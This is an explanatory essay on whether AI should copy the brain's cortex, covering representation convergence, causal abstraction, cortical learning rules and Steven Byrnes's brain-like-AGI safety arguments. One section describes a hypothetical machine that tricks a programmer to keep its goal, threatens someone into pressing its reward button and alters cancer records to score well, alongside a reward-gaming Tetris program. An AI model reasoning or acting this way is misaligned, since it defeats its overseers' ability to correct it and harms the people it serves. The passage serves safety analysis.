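Networks with different designs might end up with similar models because they are learning about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. A photograph and a caption are like two shadows of one event, and a good enough learner could infer the event from either.

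They give three reasons to expect this. Fewer internal arrangements suit a system that has to do many tasks. Larger networks are more likely to find the best arrangement. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, so large networks should avoid needlessly complicated ones. If the hypothesis is right, architecture matters less for what a system eventually learns, although it could still greatly affect how much data and computation the learning takes.

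To test the hypothesis, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language network did the same for each caption. For every item *i*, they found the *k* most similar pictures according to the vision network and the *k* most similar captions according to the language network, with *k* set to 10. They then counted how many items were in both groups:

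score(*i*) = (number of items in both groups) / *k*

If seven of the ten pictures closest to a photograph of a heron have captions among the ten closest to the heron's caption, the heron scores 0.7. The final score is the average over all items. Identical sets of neighbours would give 1, and unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

Better language models matched the vision networks more closely, but the highest score was 0.16, so the networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. They also listed cases where convergence might fail. A caption can't capture everything about watching a solar eclipse, and no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". A program that only predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that only steers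 cars. Developers might also be producing the convergence by aiming for human-like reasoning and choosing designs that suit existing chips.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later showed, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Longer lists of numbers produce more accidental similarity. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

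To correct for this, the team randomly shuffled the captions among the pictures many times, recalculating the score after each shuffle. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. A score below the threshold became zero, and a higher one became (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold). With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a score of 0.40 would become 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. One common measure compares the overall layout of all the items. The correction reduced its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall layout or exact distances. They called this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

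Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note that with only 1,024 items, two networks may choose the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. When they increased the number of items to 15 million, the agreement score between one vision network and one language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a captioned photograph of a car, the vision network might choose a car in the same pose, while the language network might choose a caption about the same model of car. Two vision networks, or two language networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so having more items to choose from does not fully explain the fall.

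Better descriptions closed only part of the gap between vision and language networks. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of different lengths for a standard set of photographs and found that agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Even with these longer captions, vision and language networks reached only 51–58% of the agreement found between two vision networks on a measure that ranks all the distances between items, and 83–92% on a measure that mostly reflects broad differences. Newer language models with better scores on reasoning tests did not match vision networks any more closely, so the earlier trend also flattened. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and others, which found that agreement also depends on how much information the two kinds of data share.

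Researchers have not settled how far convergence goes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that it extends beyond close neighbours. The links that connect a whole collection of items into a single network also converged, even after correction, but exact distances converged much less. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats convergence of the overall layout as an open question, because the answer changes with the measure and the settings. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) prefers local measures but notes that the nearest-neighbour score depends too much on sample size.

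The evidence is also of limited use in the dispute about the neocortex, because the vision and language networks that Gröger and colleagues compared were all transformers trained with backpropagation. They learned from different kinds of data, but their designs were not very different. A better test would compare a transformer with a capable system that learns by moving a sensor and storing features in reference frames. Hawkins's group has not yet built one capable enough for this comparison.

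### Three ways of being equivalent

Two networks can also do the same job while representing the world differently. We therefore need to separate the different things people mean by "functionally equivalent". Let *f* and *g* be two systems, and let *X* be the set of inputs on which someone has compared them.

| What matches | Exact condition | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *X* | Give both systems the same inputs |
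| Internal causal steps | A stated mapping pairs their internal states, and matching changes to those states have matching effects | Change a state inside one system and check that the effect is the one the other predicts |
| Behaviour in new situations | *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for inputs outside *X* too, and after further learning if the claim covers it | Give both systems unfamiliar cases |

The condition on causal steps comes from the theory of causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this theory to define what it means for a physical system to carry out an algorithm, and illustrates the definition with a task from psychology. A person sees two pairs of shapes and answers "yes" if the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and "no" otherwise. For example, the answer is "yes" for two circles and two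 stars, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a moon. The answer is "no" for two circles followed by a star with a moon.

An obvious algorithm works out *B*₁, whether the first two shapes match, then *B*₂, whether the second two match, and then checks whether *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal. To test whether a neural network does this, researchers give it two circles and two stars, for which the answer is "yes". They also run it on an example whose first pair doesn't match, and copy the activity that supposedly stores *B*₁ from that run into the original one. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change to "no". They repeat this with many examples and record how often the algorithm predicts the network's answer.

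In general, let *L* be the network and *H* the algorithm. The mapping has two parts: τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. For every change *i* that the mapping covers, the two must satisfy

τ(Run(*L* after change *i*)) = Run(*H* after change ω(*i*))

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

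Trained networks rarely store something like *B*₁ in neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the shapes task in which researchers couldn't match *B*₁ and *B*₂ to any sets of neurons, but found both after rotating the coordinates. This is like describing a position by how far north-east and north-west it is instead of how far north and east. A rotation changes only how researchers describe the network, so most people would accept it as part of the mapping.

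### Why the mapping needs limits

If researchers can use any mapping they like, the test becomes almost useless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any network can then count as carrying out any algorithm for its task, given five conditions:

- It is possible to list the inputs, as with strings of text, even if the list is infinite.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
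- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gets the task right.

The proof works because each layer still contains all the information about the input. A complicated enough mapping can identify the input from the layer's activity, run the algorithm itself and then select a state that leads to the right output, leaving the network to contribute little more than storage.

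Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With a flexible mapping, a simple algorithm for the task predicted the effects of their changes 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. With only linear mappings, such as rotations, the match came close to perfect only once the model had been trained. Although the theorem establishes that a mapping exists for any algorithm, some mappings are hard to find. For one algorithm in the shapes task, even their flexible mappings did no better than about 50%. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a mapping will work on inputs that researchers haven't tried.

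Putnam, who had done much to popularise multiple realisability, raised a similar problem in 1988. He argued that with a loose enough mapping, ordinary physical objects count as running computations. Geiger and colleagues read Sutter's theorem as a stronger version of that argument. They are willing to keep a permissive definition of carrying out an algorithm, but they say that not every case that fits it explains something. For a good explanation, they want the mapping to help predict what the system will do next.

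Their shapes task shows why. A second program could work out *D*₁, whether the first two shapes match, and then get the final answer, *D*₂, by looking up all four shapes in a table. It would never work out *B*₂, whether the second pair match. But *B*₂ is true exactly when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal, so an analyst could calculate it from them and say that the program follows the original algorithm. If arrows replaced the second pair, the original algorithm would still work once it could tell whether two arrows match, but the table would have no entry for them. The two programs give the same outputs on the old shapes, and a mapping can make their steps match, but they behave differently on new shapes.

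This also affects claims about brains. Neuroscientists often compare a network with a brain by fitting a linear mapping from recorded brain activity to the network's features, and they disagree about whether linear mappings are too permissive or too restrictive. If any mapping were allowed, someone could "find" a cortical algorithm in a transformer, or a transformer's algorithm in the neocortex, and neither result would let us predict how the system will behave.

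The case for other architectures requires a system that gives good enough results across the whole range of intellectual work, including work nobody has tested it on, but the system need not follow the same steps as the brain. Whether it would be as safe as a brain-like system is a separate question. In mathematics, a proof checker can test each new result, however the machine found it. Byrnes's company has no such checker, so its owners would have to rely on the machine's past performance to predict what it will do in a market that has changed.

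## The case that safety depends on motivation rather than on the cortex

Whether owners can trust a machine to run their company depends largely on what the machine is trying to achieve. Steven Byrnes argues that copying the cortex would not determine the machine's goals. In his view, the cortex supplies knowledge and plans, while goals come from other parts of the brain, which engineers would have to replace with their own design. A machine with a perfect copy of the cortical algorithm could be safe or dangerous, depending on that replacement.

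### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes, a physicist by training, joined Astera in about 2022, a few years before George. In *Two subsystems*, part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether they start out with any knowledge. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. Like an untrained neural network, it produces nothing useful at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies its circuits, which do specific jobs such as raising goosebumps in the cold or rewarding a hungry animal for finding food.

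Mice show why an animal needs both innate responses and a cortex that learns. They instinctively run from a dark shape growing overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The genome can't attach this instinct to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and no gene can specify in advance which cells will respond to birds. The instinct depends instead on a visual centre in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, whose responses are mostly innate. But the cortex can learn things that no instinct could cover, such as the smell of one particular tree.

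The steering subsystem also sets the goals that learning serves. Byrnes suggests that the human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so similar learning algorithms produce very different behavior.

Byrnes's division of the brain resembles the old story of a primitive "lizard brain" beneath a rational new one, but he rejects that story because the earliest vertebrates already had a precursor of the cortex half a billion years ago. Other researchers dispute where he draws the line. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he counts O'Reilly among those who think the cortex learns from scratch, and expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to disagree strongly. If the cortex does contain built-in knowledge, a faithful copy might bring some human tendencies with it, and knowledge would be harder to separate from motivation.

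### How a thought survives

Byrnes thinks the two subsystems work together in a loop. Suppose a hungry person sees a cake:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll eat that cake".
2. Hundreds or thousands of small circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, each predict one reaction of the steering subsystem. One might predict a sweet taste, another tears and another goosebumps. A particularly important one estimates how good or bad the thought is overall.
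3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about hunger, pain and so on, and produces a verdict.
4. If the verdict is good, the thought stays, leads to further thoughts and can start to move muscles. If it is bad, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
5. The steering subsystem's actual reactions then correct the assessors' predictions.

The assessors learn from their errors, much as the price-learning register did. They also connect learned ideas to inborn reactions. The steering subsystem has no representation of debt or popularity, because the cortex learns these concepts after birth. But if thoughts of debt have often come before distress, an assessor will learn to predict distress from such thoughts, and the steering subsystem can react to the prediction.

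The steering subsystem can also override the assessors' estimate of a thought's value. For example, an animal that has learned to expect something bad from a very salty taste may still be drawn to it when its body is short of salt.

Byrnes presents this account as his own hypothesis. In AI terms, it describes a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the world and estimate rewards, then uses both to plan. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he expects the safety problems of brain-like AGI to resemble those of MuZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, more than those of language models.

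### Hawkins's map and the missing half

Hawkins divides the brain in a similar way but reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he compares the neocortex to a map, which people can use for good or harm but which has no goals of its own. He argues that a machine neocortex would likewise have no greed or fear of death unless its designers deliberately added them. He sees no reason why they would build a machine that accepts one instruction and ignores all later ones. Even if they did, he argues, it would need to control most of the world's communications, production and transport to stop people from switching it off.

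Much of this is right. Knowing how to do something is different from wanting to do it, and great intelligence needn't come with a human desire for power. Byrnes agrees and gives the example of some sociopaths, who understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it and can carry out elaborate plans, but don't feel moved to behave well. Intelligence evidently doesn't depend on the usual social drives.

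However, Hawkins also wants machines that do things, such as building a settlement on Mars, and for that they need goals. Byrnes's reply is that "a cortex by itself was never the plan". On the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), he describes the reward function as a slot in the source code, where programmers can put whatever they like. He sorts the possible contents into three groups:

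| Kind of drive | Examples | Would developers include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, probably attention to human speech | Yes, because the machine wouldn't work without it |
| Human, but not needed for intelligence | Sympathy, guilt, fear of spiders | Only if they find out how it works and decide to add it |
| Unlike anything in animals | Raising a company's bank balance | Yes, because it is easy to write and useful at first |

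Leaving out the older brain therefore removes compassion along with aggression. Byrnes thinks Hawkins misses this partly because Hawkins places noble aims, such as understanding the universe, in the neocortex, and urges such as hunger in the older brain. Byrnes traces all of them to the steering subsystem. He notes that some small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus control parenting and others control aggression. He also argues that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start to fight for justice. The rodent findings show that kind behaviour can depend on inborn circuits, but don't establish that every human ideal does.

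### An AGI asked to cure cancer

Suppose engineers want a brain-like machine to cure cancer, an example Byrnes uses in *The technical alignment problem*. The reward function is computer code, so they have to translate "cure cancer" into something that code can measure. If they reward a fall in recorded cancer deaths, the machine could score well by finding a treatment or by altering the records. Programs have already exploited such gaps between the goal and the measure. One that was supposed to learn Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game indefinitely.

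Byrnes says outer alignment fails when the reward doesn't match the designers' intentions. Inner alignment fails when the machine's learned estimates of value don't match the reward. For example, if every success in training involved the same laboratory, the machine might come to value working there, whether or not that helped patients.

Now suppose the machine really does want to cure cancer, and nothing else, and a programmer is about to give it a different goal. The machine considers letting her, but predicts that it would then stop working on cancer, making a cure less likely. That thought gets a bad score, so the machine drops it. It then considers tricking her into leaving its code alone. It predicts that this would make a cure more likely, so it keeps the thought and acts on it.

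The machine resists a change of goals because it evaluates the change by the goals it already has, not because anyone gave it a drive to survive or disobey. This answers Hawkins's question about why anyone would design a machine that ignores later instructions. The same logic would give it reason to gain money and influence or copy itself. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps.

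Understanding the programmer wouldn't be enough to make the machine cooperate. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created us and meant us to eat our children. We would understand what they wanted and still refuse. The engineers could give a person a button that rewards the machine, to be pressed whenever it behaves as intended, but the machine might then threaten that person into pressing it.

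The example assumes an extreme goal, and Byrnes doesn't think every machine would reason this way. The danger comes from strong preferences about the state of the world weeks, months or years ahead. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that this makes the concern less worrying, because developers don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue to the limit, especially at the intermediate levels of ability that could help make later AIs safe. Byrnes replies that a machine with no long-term goals would achieve little, so a less careful company would overtake the one that built it. This reply depends on how companies compete as well as on how minds work.

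Language models are another reason for hope, since they usually follow instructions in a common-sense way. Byrnes credits this to training that mostly teaches them to imitate human writing. He thinks imitation makes them safer but limits their ability to work out things people haven't. He expects a brain-like machine to look for its own ways to get reward instead. This difference has shrunk because developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning. If the models stay well behaved as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of their training, Byrnes's worry will look weaker.

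### A predictor with no rewards

Engineers could avoid having to write a reward by building only Hawkins's map. The machine would learn to predict the world and answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers. Researchers call this a tool AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for the idea in 2012 but later changed his mind. Byrnes was also enthusiastic about it for a month or two, then lost confidence for three reasons.

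Most importantly, Byrnes came to see rewards as part of thinking itself. A system that learns only by prediction keeps the ideas that turn out to be true. But "I will move my arm" and "I will keep still" each come true if acted on, so accuracy alone can't determine which to choose. Hard thinking involves similar choices. Someone stuck on a proof can try a simpler case, go back a step or give up. Byrnes thinks people learn which of these works because success is rewarding. A pure predictor might do well on questions it can answer at once, but poorly on problems that take many steps.

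He also came to believe that leaving out rewards is a weaker guarantee of safety than he had hoped, since training might still produce a system with goals that nobody wrote into it. He doubted that people would be content with a tool, because they want robots and machines that get things done. Persuading everyone to stop at predictors would therefore be very hard without proof that agents would cause a catastrophe.

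Defenders of tools can cite language models in reply to the point about thinking. Text contains many worked solutions, and a model that learns to predict them can pick up the strategies of the people who wrote them. People can also supply the judgement a model lacks by breaking a problem into questions and deciding which answers to pursue. And a tool could be valuable without doing everything an agent can. A predictor could help to find proofs or drug candidates even if it could never run a company. Byrnes himself accepted that a system might manage without rewards, and didn't want to discourage others from trying.

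The history of language models gives some support to both sides. Models trained only on prediction were more capable than many people expected. But developers then added reinforcement learning, and by 2025 they were selling agents that wrote and ran software. This fits Byrnes's view that people want more than tools, though it doesn't show that tools would have been unsafe.

### Choosing the goals or copying the instincts

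In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two broad ways to make the machine's drives safe, if it must have them. For a controlled AGI, designers decide what the machine should want, such as doing whatever its supervisor asks, and use rewards and other methods to make it want that. They would trust it because they knew its goals. For a social-instinct AGI, designers work out which innate drives lead people to be kind and fair, then build edited versions into the machine. They wouldn't know exactly what it would end up wanting, but would trust it because they understood how its goals develop.

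Byrnes is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts, because people sometimes behave altruistically, while nature contains no example of a controlled AGI. He doesn't want to copy human drives unchanged, since they include pleasure in other people's misfortunes and a lust for power. He thinks the circuits behind that pleasure are separate from those behind compassion for friends, so designers might weaken the former and strengthen the latter. But this could have side effects, and other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

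Human behaviour would also be an unreliable guide to how such a machine would behave. It wouldn't grow up in a human body or at human speed, and it might have ten times as many neurons as a human brain. Its designers would probably have reproduced only some of the relevant circuits. To show that the machine would be decent, they would need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral feelings, which nobody has.

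A loving upbringing wouldn't make up for missing instincts. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth as members of the family, sometimes with horrifying results. In a 2017 paper, Jilk and others propose giving a machine human-like social instincts and then raising it among people. Byrnes thinks this might work, but that if the machine keeps learning, the outside world will eventually shape it more than its childhood did. To save time, developers might let young AIs grow up with one another at high speed. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Byrnes warned that such AIs could learn to care about other AIs but not about people.

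He recommends working on both designs, which can be combined. Social instincts could serve as a safeguard in case a controlled AGI behaves unexpectedly, and methods for controlling goals could help designers correct a social-instinct AGI. Both would face pressure from competitors willing to remove the controls or the kindness to get faster results.

### What the brain's own teachers might offer

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, takes a more hopeful view in an essay for Asterisk magazine. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the architecture and learning rule of a learning machine but have hardly explored the signals that train it. Evolution has had to find such signals, because the ultimate reward of having descendants comes far too late for an animal to learn from it. Brains therefore supply many earlier rewards for things like food, play and company. Marblestone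 calls this the "sweet lesson" of neuroscience, in answer to Sutton's "bitter lesson".

Byrnes uses laughter as an example of how a simple signal could come to cover complicated ideas. He proposes that an inborn circuit triggers laughter when there are signs of mild danger but the person is basically safe. Tickling or peekaboo is enough to trigger it in babies. As a child grows, an assessor learns to predict the same reaction to social awkwardness and surprise, and eventually to jokes. If kindness develops in a similar way, engineers might be able to look for the simpler signals it grows from instead of defining it in code.

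Marblestone cites evidence from mice, songbirds and fruit flies. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song, and their dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note they sing matches it. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate, so the reward depends on a memory and a social situation as well as on the sound. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre.

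These findings make it likely that brains use many specialised training signals. They support Byrnes's Thought Assessors less directly, because we can't infer what cells compute from a count of their types, and other mechanisms could produce the songbird's signals. Marblestone himself calls the theory "far from validated in its details". He thinks testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years, and that even a perfect understanding of human drives might not carry over to a superintelligent machine. He adds that the theory has little to offer AI safety if language models can reach AGI without a brain-like design.

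Marblestone also co-wrote a much broader survey, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, in which Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) examine seven ways brain research might make AI safer, from detailed brain simulations to training AI systems on recordings of brain activity. They don't assume that a brain-like machine would be safe, since people wage war, favour their own groups and are easily manipulated. They recommend copying only selected properties, chiefly perception that keeps working in unfamiliar conditions, and the ability to cooperate and understand what others are thinking.

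One of the seven ways is to infer the brain's reward functions, and the survey suggests using dopamine signals to do it. In a standard theory, these signals report how much better or worse things went than expected. If we ignore the discount for delayed rewards, then

prediction error = reward + value of new situation − value of old situation

Suppose a rat turns a corner, the value of its situation rises from 2 to 5, and its dopamine neurons signal an error of 4. The reward for turning the corner must have been 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. With enough measurements like this, researchers could in principle reconstruct what the brain rewards.

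In practice, researchers would have to estimate the values too, and dopamine neurons differ from one another and change their responses with the animal's state. Another method infers rewards from behaviour, but many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Someone who shares food may feel sympathy or want to be admired, and these motives would lead to different actions when nobody was watching. Mineault and colleagues add that such methods have been limited to simple settings, and that most human experiments use artificial tasks, such as gambling games, that reveal little about social drives.

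### Where Blake Richards disagrees

Byrnes also has critics who agree with much of his neuroscience. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University and the research institute Mila, studies how the cortex might do something similar to backpropagation. Like Byrnes, he thinks that the cortex learns during life by reducing errors or costs, and that a machine could in principle do anything a brain can. But in a 2022 podcast interview he objected to the term "AGI", partly because he thinks systems have to specialise, so there is little reason to expect one that is excellent at folding proteins to be good at directing traffic. He was also more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control.

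Byrnes replies that generality doesn't require one system to have every skill in advance. A capable person who needs to know a protein's shape can download a program that predicts it, or learn enough to write one. A machine that could do this for any problem would be general in the sense that matters for safety. He also sees no need to choose between worrying about misuse and worrying about loss of control, since both could be serious.

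Since 2022, the case for specialisation has weakened because a single language model can do a wide range of work. Language models have also learned to call other programs when necessary. But neither development shows that one machine can pursue a goal of its own for years against human opposition, which is the kind of generality Byrnes's fear depends on.

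## Is there one cortical algorithm, and is it known?

Hawkins and O'Reilly disagree about how the neocortex learns, but both expect its regions to learn in much the same way. If they are wrong, engineers would have to find and copy several learning procedures instead of one. Even if there is only one, researchers still have to identify it, and the leading candidates contradict each other.

### Giving a region another region's job

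Newborn ferrets have very immature brains, which allowed Mriganka Sur and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to redirect the nerve fibres from the animals' eyes. The team cut off the usual inputs to the auditory part of the thalamus, and fibres from the retina grew into it instead, so the auditory cortex received visual signals. In 2000 Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported that many cells in the auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, and that cells that responded to similar angles lay close together, as in a normal visual cortex.

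Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could see with this tissue. They rewired one side of the brain and taught the animals to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light. During training, they showed the light only to the normal side. When they later showed the light to the rewired side, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light.

The tissue didn't become a normal visual cortex, though. Its map of edge orientations was less orderly, and the ferrets saw less detail with it. Vision and hearing also have more in common with each other than either has with planning, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the frontal cortex learns the way sensory cortex does.

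Studies of blind people give similar evidence. The visual cortex of someone blind from an early age becomes active when they read Braille, and it seems to help them read. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues applied magnetic pulses over the visual cortex, which caused blind readers to make mistakes but not sighted people identifying raised letters by touch. A few years later, Hamilton and others described a woman, blind from early life, who could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides, although she could still feel the dots.

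Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute the usual reading of such cases in *Against Cortical Reorganisation* (2023). They argue that cortical regions already receive weak signals from other senses, and that losing the main input strengthens an ability the region had all along. This weakens the evidence for a learning procedure that can take on any job. But it doesn't support the view that regions are narrow specialists either, because on their account the visual cortex was never purely visual.

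### How much the regions differ

In 1980 Rockel, Hiorns and Powell counted neurons in narrow strips running through the full depth of the cortex. They found about 110 per strip in several regions of five species, from mice to humans, but roughly two and a half times as many in the primary visual cortex of primates. Later counts found more variation. The layers also differ between regions. Layer 4, where sensory signals arrive, is thick and subdivided in the primate visual cortex and hard to make out in the motor cortex.

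Biologists can now also sort cells by the genes they use. Whether two regions look alike then depends on how finely the cells are sorted. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues sorted nearly 24,000 cells from the visual cortex and a frontal motor area of mice into 133 types. The two areas shared almost all their inhibitory types, but most excitatory types occurred in only one of them. In 2023 Jorstad and others compared eight areas of the human cortex and found the same 24 broad cell classes in all of them, in different proportions.

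In 2025, the MICrONS project, an American collaboration, published a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that tissue while the mouse watched videos. Using these data, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that excitatory neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both within a visual area and between areas.

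Uniformity predicts general wiring rules like this one, but the map covers only visual areas in one mouse. It also doesn't show how the connections formed. Hebbian learning would produce them, since cells that respond to the same things are often active together. But Ding and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial networks they trained on a simple classification task, so learning from errors can produce it too.

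Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams challenged a different part of Mountcastle's proposal in *The cortical column: a structure without a function* (2005). Some squirrel monkeys have clear stripes in the visual cortex where cells favour one eye, while others have none, and there is no known difference in how well they see. Horton and Adams concluded that after half a century nobody had found what columns were for. This is more of a problem for Hawkins, who treats the column as a complete modelling system, than for O'Reilly, whose learning rule operates at individual synapses.

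Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean suggested in *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) that the cortex might contain many kinds of computational block, for operations such as holding something in memory or controlling where information goes, instead of using one algorithm throughout. A chip can work like this, with similar hardware set up to do different things in different places.

Species may differ as well. Hawkins thinks the human cortex expanded quickly because evolution copied an existing circuit. *Beyond scaling* (Wack, 2026) proposes instead that rodents, non-human primates, humans and cetaceans each have a distinct architecture for delivering feedback. One piece of evidence is that human neurons have fewer ion channels than predicted by a rule that holds for nine other mammals. However, all four architectures deliver some form of backpropagated feedback, so they could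 still share a learning principle.

Hawkins accepts that cortical regions vary and says Mountcastle knew it. He thinks the question is how much they share, and that the evidence points to "a huge amount of commonality". This is reasonable, but it makes the claim that the cortex is uniform harder to refute, because a difference between two regions could come from different settings of the same algorithm or from different algorithms.

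The same learning algorithm can produce models that perform different computations. For example, engineers use backpropagation to train both image and language networks, which have different layouts and carry out different operations. Similarly, Marcus and colleagues could be right that the adult cortex performs a variety of computations, and Mountcastle could be right that its regions acquired them by a common procedure. Similarities or differences in cells and wiring don't establish whether the regions share a learning rule.

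The evidence therefore best supports a modest version of uniformity, in which regions share many of their learning mechanisms but start with different wiring, cells and inputs. A stronger version, in which every region carries out the same computation, fits the evidence poorly. To learn more, researchers would need to compare how synapses learn in different regions.

### Why backpropagation looks wrong for a brain

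The main difficulty for any account of cortical learning is that a mistake may appear many connections away from the synapse that caused it. For example, in a chain of three neurons, the first might have an activity of 1. Its connection to the middle neuron has a strength of 2, so the middle neuron's activity is 2. The next connection has a strength of 3, so the last neuron's activity is 6. It should be 7, so the error is 1.

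Backpropagation changes each connection in proportion to its influence on the error:

change in second connection ∝ error × middle activity = 1 × 2 = 2

change in first connection ∝ error × second connection × first activity = 1 × 3 × 1 = 3

The change in the first connection depends on the strength of the second, which is a different synapse on a different cell. In a deep network, it depends on all the connections further along (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025, *μPC*). The brain would need a physical way to get this information to the right place. It would also need to keep the error separate from ordinary activity and deliver it at the right time. Francis Crick was already sceptical in 1989 that the brain does this.

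But these objections apply to exact backpropagation, and a brain might learn well enough with an approximation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and others showed that small networks can learn even when errors travel back through fixed random connections, because the forward connections adapt to them. Two years later, Bartunov and colleagues found that this method did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A biologically plausible rule isn't much use to engineers unless it also works in large networks.

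### O'Reilly's rule: learn from the change

O'Reilly proposes that the cortex has no need for a separate error signal, because the error is the change in a neuron's activity between a prediction and the outcome. A cycle lasts about 200 milliseconds. Suppose someone watches a mug slide towards the edge of a table:

1. Higher visual areas predict what will happen next. Many fairly weak fibres from layer 6 carry the prediction to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the visual cortex.
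2. The pulvinar sends the predicted pattern back, and the cortex settles into a state that fits it.
3. Layer 5 cells in a lower visual area fire a burst. Their connections to the pulvinar are few but very strong, so the pattern there switches from the prediction to what actually happened.
4. The new pattern spreads through the cortex, where neurons excite each other in both directions. Activity rises where the prediction was too low and falls where it was too high.
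5. Synapses strengthen where activity rose on both sides and weaken where it fell.

In the chain of three neurons, the outcome raises the last neuron's activity from 6 to 7. The last neuron then excites the middle one more, by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection back. If that connection is about as strong as the forward one, the increase in the middle neuron's activity includes the factor of 3 that backpropagation uses, so the first synapse can change by the right amount using only the activity of the two cells it joins.

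Let *x* be the activity of the sending cell and *y* that of the receiving cell, with a minus sign for the prediction and a plus sign for the outcome. The change in the connection's strength is then

Δ*w* = *x*⁺*y*⁺ − *x*⁻*y*⁻

A synapse could calculate such a difference by comparing two running averages of the same signal, one fast and one slow. Suppose both averages have settled at 25 when the signal rises to 50. At each step, the fast average moves half of the remaining way to the signal's new value, and the slow one moves a tenth. After two steps they are 43.75 and 29.75, so the fast average minus the slow one is 14. If the signal drops from 50 to 25 instead, the difference is −14. If the signal doesn't change, the difference stays at zero.

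O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes track these averages. Calcium entering the synapse drives both, but CaMKII strengthens the connection and DAPK1 weakens it. The scheme would work if CaMKII responded faster than DAPK1. The timing must also keep the synapse from treating the initial rise from silence, which occurs even in a steady burst of activity, as evidence of an error.

O'Reilly also argues from engineering. Backpropagation trains nearly all of today's most capable networks, and he writes that "nothing else even comes close". Since human brains are evidently capable, he concludes that they must use something similar. This is good evidence that backpropagation is powerful enough, but weaker evidence that the brain uses it. Engineers have spent decades building chips and software suited to backpropagation, and evolution may have found a method they haven't. O'Reilly thinks such an undiscovered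 method is increasingly unlikely, given how many alternatives researchers have tried.

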